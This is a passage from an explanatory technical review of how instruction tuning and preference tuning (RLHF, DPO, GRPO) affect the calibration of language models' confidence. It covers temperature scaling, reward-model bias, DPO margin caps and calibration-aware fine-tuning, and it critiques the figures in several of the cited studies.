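*Temperature scaling* raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. Suppose a tuned model gives one option 97% and each of the other three 1%. At T = 2.5, the value that Kadavath and colleagues used, the power is 0.4. The first option's probability becomes 0.988 and each of the others becomes 0.158, which rescale to 67.5% and 10.8%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

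If T = 2.5 recovers something close to the base model's probabilities, tuning must have raised them to roughly the power 2.5. The ideal tuned model described in the previous section would do this if its reward favoured answers in proportion to the logarithm of their base probability, so that tuning mostly strengthened existing preferences. If the reward instead gave the favoured answer the same advantage on every question, no single temperature could restore the base probabilities. In the earlier example, such a reward raised a 60% answer to 98.8% and an 80% answer to 99.5%. A temperature of 2.5 lowers these only to 85% and 90%. Restoring the first would take a temperature of about 11, and restoring the second would take about 4.

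The improvement from temperature scaling suggests that this round of RLHF sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly and left most of their information intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. For example, if training makes a model nearly certain of many wrong answers, raising the temperature lowers its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Temperature scaling also requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers, so it doesn't help someone who sees only the model's replies.

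Temperature scaling worked less well in a later paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and four other tuned models on trivia, science questions and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. For ChatGPT, a fitted temperature reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.256 to 0.180 on the science questions and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA, which left about 70% of the error in both cases. This may be partly because of how confidence was measured. ChatGPT didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question and used the share that agreed. Overconfidence is greatest when all ten agree, but a temperature can't lower the estimated confidence on those questions, because it is 100% and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

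### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI drew wide attention to the problem in March 2023, when it published calibration plots for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects and has four options per question. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, and the tuned model had an ECE of 0.074.

The plots cover one model, one type of question and one signal, the probabilities of the letters A to D. They also pool all four options for each question, which makes overconfidence look smaller. The always-certain model from the first section, with 69% accuracy, has an ECE of 0.31 if only the chosen option counts. If all four count, three quarters of the entries have 0% confidence, but only about 10% of those are correct, so the ECE falls to 0.155. The contrast between the two GPT-4 versions is still clear, but the tuned version's ECE of 0.074 isn't comparable with one calculated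 from chosen answers alone.

Tian and colleagues soon found the same pattern in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. The chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated than the base version's. But two studies from 2023 found cases in which preference tuning did no measurable harm or even helped, so *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) overstates the problem when it calls poor calibration a universal issue in preference-tuned models.

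### Separating instruction tuning from RLHF

A released chat model has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, so comparing it with its base model can't show which stage caused any difference. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the two stages separately on Meta's LLaMA-7B. They measured calibration on ordinary next-token prediction, on the names of people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and on MMLU.

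Zhu and colleagues found that calibration worsened during the first stage of tuning, which was SFT on instructions paired with responses, often called instruction tuning. It worsened most with Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, and less with an equal amount of data from OpenAssistant, whose conversations came from volunteers. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, perhaps because it had learned to follow the exam's instructions, but its calibration worsened in later passes. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model for three passes and found no significant further change in calibration.

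This is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only stage that can cause the problem, but weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless, because the two stages updated the model differently. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their own SFT experiments, calibration error often grew by only about 0.001 as training continued with LoRA, while full fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse. RLHF might therefore have done more harm if it had updated all the weights. Their RLHF stage also used GPT-4's rankings of responses instead of people's.

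The harm from SFT is consistent with the earlier argument about cross-entropy, which encourages a model to match its training examples whether or not they reflect what the model knows. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern to Zhu and colleagues, finding that confidence was well calibrated after SFT and less so after GRPO or DPO. But its SFT examples were correct answers to benchmarks such as TriviaQA, which it also used for testing. Training on those examples taught the model to give correct answers, whereas training on Alpaca mainly teaches a model to write like another model.

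The method of preference tuning matters too. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with their own method of the same name, also on LLaMA-7B. The model writes a batch of responses, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on it with cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They applied both methods to the base model and to a version already trained with SFT on 12,379 examples from the Dolly dataset. The table gives the calibration error on MMLU, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bins. The square root gives a typical gap, so 0.0081 corresponds to 9 percentage points.

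| Starting model | Before preference tuning | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

RLHF improved the base model's calibration, but this is weak evidence about successful preference tuning, because the same run didn't significantly raise the model's reward. The second row is better evidence, because both methods raised the reward considerably. RLHF made calibration slightly worse there and SuperHF made it better, so preference tuning can achieve its aim without increasing calibration error. SFT also lowered calibration error in this study, from 0.0212 to 0.0081, although Zhu and colleagues found that it mostly harmed calibration in the same base model. The two studies used different datasets and measures, so the effect of instruction tuning evidently depends on the instructions and responses.

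Mukobi and colleagues speculate that SuperHF's cross-entropy loss explains its advantage. The penalty could also explain it, because SuperHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the opposite direction. In the earlier notation, RLHF's penalty is proportional to Σ π log(π / π₀), and SuperHF's to Σ π₀ log(π₀ / π). Suppose the starting model gives two answers 60% and 40%, and tuning raises the first to 98.8%. The RLHF divergence is then 0.45 and the SuperHF divergence 1.10. As the first answer approaches 100%, RLHF's divergence approaches 0.51, while SuperHF's grows without limit. SuperHF's penalty therefore discourages complete certainty much more strongly. The experiment changed the loss and the penalty together, so we can't tell which preserved calibration.

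### Tuned weights and the chat template

A tuned model has different weights from its base model, and people usually prompt it differently too. They use a *chat template*, which marks each turn of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. Tuned models learn this format, and researchers had normally tested them in it, so a loss of calibration could have come from the format instead of the weights.

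Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took six pairs of open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and tested them on MMLU in three conditions:

- the base model with a plain prompt;
- the tuned model with the same plain prompt;
- the tuned model with its chat template.

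The first two conditions differ in their weights, and the last two differ mostly in the template. Average ECE rose by 13.1 percentage points, from 0.062 in the base models to 0.193 in the tuned models with the plain prompt, and the template added another 2.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points between the first two conditions and by 1.1 between the last two. The tuned weights therefore account for more than four fifths of the increase in calibration error.

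The averages hide large differences between models, as three of the six pairs show:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

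All six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models, with total increases in expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 5 points in the larger Llama to 36 in the smaller Gemma. In the smaller Llama, the template raised ECE almost as much as the change in weights did. In each family, the larger model's ECE rose at most about half as much as the smaller model's. Three families are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, especially since developers may tune small and large models differently.

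The tuned Gemma 3 (4B) is almost always certain of its answer, so its error rate (0.419), ECE (0.421) and Brier score (0.416) are nearly equal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe pooling all four options, as OpenAI did, but a pooled Brier score couldn't exceed 0.36 at this accuracy, so the numbers appear to count only the chosen option. No single temperature would account for the difference between the base and tuned models in all six pairs, so the temperature adjustment that worked for Anthropic's model in 2022 would at least need a separate setting for each model.

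### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence, in three ways. In the first, known as P(True), they asked whether a proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of the token "true". In the second, they asked for a percentage, and in the third, for a phrase on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models had a higher ECE than their base models on every measure, with or without the template.

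They then tested whether it matters who appears to have given the answer. In one version of the prompt, the answer stood in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it. In the other, the same answer stood in the user's turn. Averaged over the six tuned models, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn:

- by 15.8 percentage points for P(True);
- by 18.1 points for stated percentages;
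- by 26.8 points for confidence in words.

GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The bias also appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have shifted confidence in the opposite direction.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process of writing answers, assuming it wouldn't have given one without good reason. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, so most weren't answers the model would have chosen. Placing an answer there seems to be enough to raise the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that language models typically have no explicit way to tell whether they wrote a text, and a chat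 template provides one. Part of the effect might come from a slight difference in wording, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

A simple way to reduce this bias is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident it is. On MMLU this reduced ECE by between 9.8 and 26.1 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The reduction was partly due to the test, because three quarters of the answers the model had to judge were wrong, and almost anything that lowered its confidence overall would have lowered ECE. On the version of MMLU without listed options, the reduction was between 6.3 and 18.1 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC and found no clear separation between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers, so the change may reduce overconfidence without making errors easier to spot.

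It is also unclear whether preference tuning creates the bias. A base model hasn't learned to act as an assistant, so the experiment has no pre-tuning baseline.

### Stated confidence compared in two ways

The finding that tuning harms the calibration of stated confidence appears to conflict with Tian and colleagues' result that stated confidence was better calibrated than model probabilities in most of the RLHF models they tested. On trivia, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 when confidence was measured by agreement among ten samples, and 0.024 when the model gave an answer with the probability that it was right. On science questions, using stated probabilities lowered ECE only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.056. Prompting a model to consider alternatives apparently makes it less confident in its first answer, as it does with people.

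Tian and colleagues compared a tuned model's probabilities with its stated confidence, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared one signal before and after tuning. Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.05 for its probabilities and 0.10 for its stated confidence, and tuning raises these to 0.25 and 0.15. Stated confidence is then the better signal in the tuned model, although it is worse than it was before tuning. Tian and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence in base models, so their result can't show whether tuning worsens its calibration.

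The levels of error in the two studies aren't comparable either. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the tuned models with the template. The models had to judge all four options separately, and only one in four was right, so a model that said 86% every time would score 0.61. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's best guess, which was right much more often on easy trivia.

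Even in tuned models, stated confidence doesn't always have the advantage. For Claude 1, ECE on the science questions was 0.216 for sampling agreement and 0.265 for stated confidence. The ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence on those questions rose from 0.234 to 0.340 when the prompt asked for the answer first and the probability in a second turn. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B on trivia, stated confidence lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but it had a worse Brier score after temperature scaling (0.186 against 0.156) and was worse at identifying answers a user could safely rely on. On the much harder MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found stated confidence far worse calibrated than token probabilities. These results are a reason to test both signals on questions similar to those a tuned model will be used for before trusting either.

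### Limits of before-and-after comparisons

Most of these comparisons treat all the training stages after pretraining as one step. "Tuned" Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have learned from example responses and from rewards, in proportions that vary by developer. The 36-point increase in Gemma's ECE could come from any of these stages or a combination of them. Zhu and colleagues and Mukobi and colleagues separated SFT from preference tuning, but on a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. A modern "base" model may also have already seen instructions and reasoning traces during its training, as Olmo 3 illustrates.

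Prompts also complicate these comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues found that base models became better calibrated when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so the size of the gap between a base model and its tuned version depends partly on how much help the base model gets. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using the same plain prompt for both. But when they added the chat template, they also changed the instruction from a description of a multiple-choice question to a command to answer one, so the 2.7 points may not all come from the template. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that models can give quite different distributions of answers to questions that mean the same thing, and that spreading the samples over several paraphrases made the models' uncertainty a better guide to their errors. A comparison that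 uses only one wording can't distinguish a general loss of calibration from a poor fit between the model and that wording.

Higher accuracy by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE, so the measured increase in ECE probably understates the harm tuning does to calibration. The tuned models in the 2026 study were 4.8 points more accurate on average, so their confidence must have risen by more than the increase in ECE. In Gemma 3 (4B), average confidence rose from somewhere between 43% and 56% to nearly 100%, while accuracy rose by 9 points. The increase in ECE was also not proportional to the gain in accuracy. Llama 3.1 (70B) gained 5.3 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by 5 points, and Qwen3 (30B) gained only 1.8 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by almost 10. If miscalibration were simply a consequence of greater capability, one would expect the largest increases in ECE in the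 models that gained the most accuracy.

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, where researchers can read a model's confidence directly from the probabilities of four letters. Chat models tend to open a reply with a word such as "Sure", so the probability of a letter as the first token may not reflect what they would answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions and also found many overconfident tuned models, so the exam format is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But multiple choice tests only how well a model weighs the listed options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even their largest base model, which was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, became much less accurate and worse calibrated. It chose the new option too rarely, and 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

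## Training experiments on preference tuning

Overconfidence after preference tuning might come from the loss function, the choice of examples, too much training or a bias in the reward model. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one part at a time and retraining the model.

### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tested reward models. They took responses from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, and made two copies of each. They added a random stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and a confidence of 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the response was a rejected one. A DPO-trained model, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores, had the same bias.

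This bias can directly affect stated confidence only when responses include a confidence, and ordinary prompts rarely ask for one. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, both on ordinary prompts and on a set in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence. They also tried two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C. The table shows their results averaged over six tests on which the models answered without written reasoning.

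| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B don't support their claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. ECE fell in nine of 12 cases, including the tests with written reasoning, mostly because accuracy rose. AUROC rose in six and fell in six. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose more often than it fell, typically by less than two percentage points.

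When some training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, PPO produced a model that almost always said it was certain. Its ECE (0.459) was nearly equal to its error rate (46.2%), and its AUROC was close to 0.5. PPO-M, which used the same kind of prompts but a corrected reward model, had an ECE 0.084 lower. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence, at least when some training prompts ask for a confidence.

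PPO-M corrects the reward model by training it further on the same response with high and low confidence. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if the response is a preferred one, and the low-confidence copy higher if it is a rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the stated confidence s from the response, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

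reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

If the model stated 90% confidence, a response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8.

Both corrections lowered ECE, but AUROC was about the same as after SFT. They made the model less confident overall without making its confidence much better at identifying errors. One likely reason is that both use response quality, as measured by the reward model, as a substitute for correctness, and a response can be preferred for its style.

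The correction worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues took a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO and trained it further on preference pairs and the same comparisons of high and low confidence. On direct answers, average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609, with little change in accuracy. Training on the same pairs without the comparisons gave an ECE of 0.325 and an AUROC of 0.541. So the improvement in AUROC came from the comparisons, and DPO can improve calibration if its examples reward it.

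*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to long answers that contain many claims. Its method corrects the stated confidences in a response to match which claims are right, then uses DPO to make the corrected version more likely than the original. The paper's rationale for using DPO is that the two versions differ only in confidence, while the responses sampled in GRPO also differ in what they claim, which makes a reward for calibration noisy.

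### Why nothing in the DPO loss limits the margin

A biased reward model may explain overconfidence in words, but DPO can also sharpen token probabilities through its loss function. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the *margin* measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred one:

Δ = log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)).

As before, π₀ is the starting model and π is the tuned one. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It is 0.69 when the margin Δ is zero, 0.13 when βΔ is 2, and 0.007 when βΔ is 5. Its slope, −βσ(−βΔ), approaches zero as Δ grows but is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss further.

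This appears to conflict with the earlier result that DPO has the same finite optimum as RLHF. The difference lies in the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁, and the dataset records all their choices. The average loss is then

−0.7 log σ(βΔ) − 0.3 log σ(−βΔ),

which is lowest at βΔ = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But if the dataset contains each pair only once, with one winner, no opposing choice pulls the margin back.

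*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes poor calibration to *preference collapse*, in which the preferred response's share of the two responses' combined probability exceeds the share of people who preferred it. This can happen even without repeated or one-sided data. With a typical β of 0.1, the finite optimum above multiplies the odds of y₁ by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If the responses started out equally likely, y₁ would end up with 99.98% of their combined probability, although only 70% of people preferred it.

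The paper proposes that this tendency to strongly favour one response carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't vary the strength of this tendency to see whether calibration changes with it.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the DPO loss, that on questions about facts the model doesn't know, the growing margin between preferred and rejected responses must drive the probability of the model's top answer toward 1. This doesn't follow, because the margin also grows when the rejected response becomes less likely, and the lost probability can go to some third response. The argument also concerns only pairs in the training data, and training stops after a finite number of steps. It shows that the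 loss doesn't limit the margin, but only experiments can show how much the model's confidence rises on other questions.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. One tuned model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence. Two annotators checked 500 of these confident errors and confirmed that 493 of the answers were wrong.

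| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times |

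The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, which is surprising and makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lower accuracy may account for between a fifth and two fifths of the rise in ECE, which went from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. It can't account for the increase in confident errors, which was at least tenfold, while total errors rose by only 14% to 24%.

Confident right answers also became more common, so the raw counts exaggerate the loss of reliability. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, 3% to 4% were wrong in the base models, as expected with good calibration, compared with 11% to 26% in the tuned models. A user who trusted only these answers would encounter errors roughly three to ten times as often with the tuned models.

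Prompts differed as well. The base models saw an instruction and two worked examples, while the tuned models saw the instruction in their chat template and no examples. Huang and colleagues ran a control in which the tuned models also received a plain prompt:

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
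| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but switching to the plain prompt removed 49% of the increase in Mistral, 66% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, which suggests otherwise. They also describe the plain prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but it lacked the instruction and examples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who used the same prompt for base and tuned models, attributed more than four fifths of the rise in ECE to the weights. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt that moves many answers from 94% to 96% confidence can greatly change the number of errors above a threshold while changing ECE only slightly.

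The paper's results are also inconsistent. Tuning multiplied Qwen3-8B's confident errors by 35 in the main comparison but by 10 in the prompt test. In a breakdown by dataset, the tuned models are more accurate than the base models. Mistral-7B's accuracy rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, which can't average to the overall fall from 52.3% to 41.6% that the paper reports. The specific ratios and the loss of accuracy are therefore unreliable. The finding that tuning increases confident errors is better supported, because they at least quadrupled in every version of the comparison.

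### Confident errors at each stage of training

The same paper follows Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, through each stage of its training:

| Stage | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
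| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so the falling values mean that the probability for the first token is concentrated on fewer options. SFT quadrupled the confident errors, and DPO then more than doubled them. Answers were only about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length are unlikely to explain the increase. The result fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning can harm calibration, and the earlier comparison of Mistral versions, in which DPO harmed it. But the stages used different data and came in a fixed order, so each might have contributed a different amount in another training recipe.

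A second sequence, built on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the SFT model answered in longer phrases, and variation in wording lowers the average token probability even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. At a confidence threshold of 80% instead of 95%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy to avoid the effect of wording, but that may fail when a model answers in sentences, because the first word may be one such as "The".

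### Repeated samples and late layers

Huang and colleagues report that tuning also made repeated sampling much less useful for finding errors. They measured *semantic entropy*, the spread of meanings among several sampled answers. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones, with no breakdown by model. Their more detailed tests used only answers with at least 95% confidence. On these, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. Low values are unsurprising here, because a model will usually repeat an answer it gives such high probability. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen on the same answers, so they kept some information that sampling missed.

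To find where in the network the overconfidence arises, Huang and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the two highest scores stayed near zero through layer 26 and then grew past 4 within a few layers. But they selected only answers with at least 95% final confidence, which guarantees a large gap at the end. The gap grew similarly for right and wrong answers, and in the base and tuned models. Confident errors settled on their final token at layer 27.9 on average in the base model and 28.4 in the tuned model. This network seems to reach any confident answer this way, so the late growth isn't evidence that tuning created a new mechanism.

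### Capping the margin

If the unlimited DPO margin causes confident errors, a limit on it should prevent them. Huang and colleagues replaced βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V),

where H is the starting model's entropy at the first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, that pair has no further effect on the model. The ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model is certain, and about 2.3 when its entropy is half the maximum.

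They tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already made 1,615 confident errors, by training it on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten passes:

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
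| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The cap reduced confident errors by 35.3% after eight passes, but by only 2.4% after one. Ordinary DPO had added few confident errors after one pass, so the cap had little to prevent. The experiment supports the margin argument when training is prolonged and the dataset is small. It doesn't show that the same mechanism produced the 1,615 errors the model started with, and the cap removed few of those.

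The cap also didn't prevent overconfidence in general. With capped training, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while accuracy stayed at 47.6%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 84% after ten passes, with or without the cap. The capped model had a lower ECE than the uncapped model because it was more accurate, although it also made fewer errors with confidence above the 95% threshold.

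Further runs suggest that the effect depends on the training set-up and the model. After one pass of ordinary DPO, the model made 1,701 confident errors with β = 0.05, which ties it less closely to the starting model, and 1,595 with β = 0.2. Using a different preference dataset raised the count from 1,630 to 1,718. On Qwen3-8B, DPO produced no runaway margin, and the cap made little difference.

### Fine-tuning after preference tuning

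Developers can also try to repair a preference-tuned model afterwards. The method in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, called calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model with cross-entropy on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested it on other questions from the same three datasets and on a fourth dataset, ARC-Challenge, that they hadn't used for training. The table compares its ECE with that of temperature scaling:

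| Model | Same datasets: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

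Accuracy rose slightly in all four models on the familiar datasets and on ARC-Challenge. In GPT-4's comparisons with the original models' responses, the fine-tuned models won between 46% and 62% of the time. They therefore kept most of what people value in preference tuning while losing much of the overconfidence. On the unfamiliar dataset, however, simple temperature scaling did at least as well for two of the four models.

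The researchers deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, so their results can't show how common the problem is. They note that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. They tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, so the repair might not extend to answers in the model's own words.

A stronger version of the fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. The researchers attribute this to an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. But a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, like the always-69% model in the first section, has an ECE of zero however accurate it is. The trade-off therefore comes from the limits of this training method, and higher accuracy doesn't generally require worse calibration.

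*Know When You're Wrong* compares ways of further training an already tuned model, using the same questions for each. Both SFT and DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 78.2% to 82.0% with SFT and 81.3% with DPO. SFT also lowered ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO lowered ECE to 0.117 but also lowered AUROC to 0.785, so ECE alone would give too favorable a view of its effect on the model's confidence.

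A confidence threshold is more useful with a calibrated model than with a sharpened one. The researchers had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a chosen threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions for which the original model looked up documents rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had intermediate confidence. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model checked its answers.

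DPO may also make a model worse at detecting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to verify its answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the training examples. The tuned models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot. A fairer test would compare how often each version flags the same wrong answers.

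## Training experiments on reasoning and confidence

Rewarding a model only for its final answer gives it no incentive to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined how training with this kind of reward affected models' stated confidence, then added a calibration term to the reward.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs per question, but they had removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so it often had to guess. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the distortion described earlier can't account for their results.

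One version of the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers asked for its confidence only after training. The other version had to state its confidence after every answer during training, and its reward also included a Brier score for that confidence. The table compares the two versions on HotpotQA questions supplied with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other tests covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

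| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
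| Six other tests | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

### A model that is always certain

After correctness-only training, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. On the other tests it got 46% wrong, and both measures were 0.46. AUROC was 0.50 in both cases. The always-certain model in the first section would have the same scores at these error rates, and almost all of the trained model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%.

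ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly. The base model's average confidence was at most about 93% on both sets of questions, since average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and training raised it to nearly 100%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than made up for the extra confidence. On the other tests, accuracy rose by less than a point, so ECE increased.

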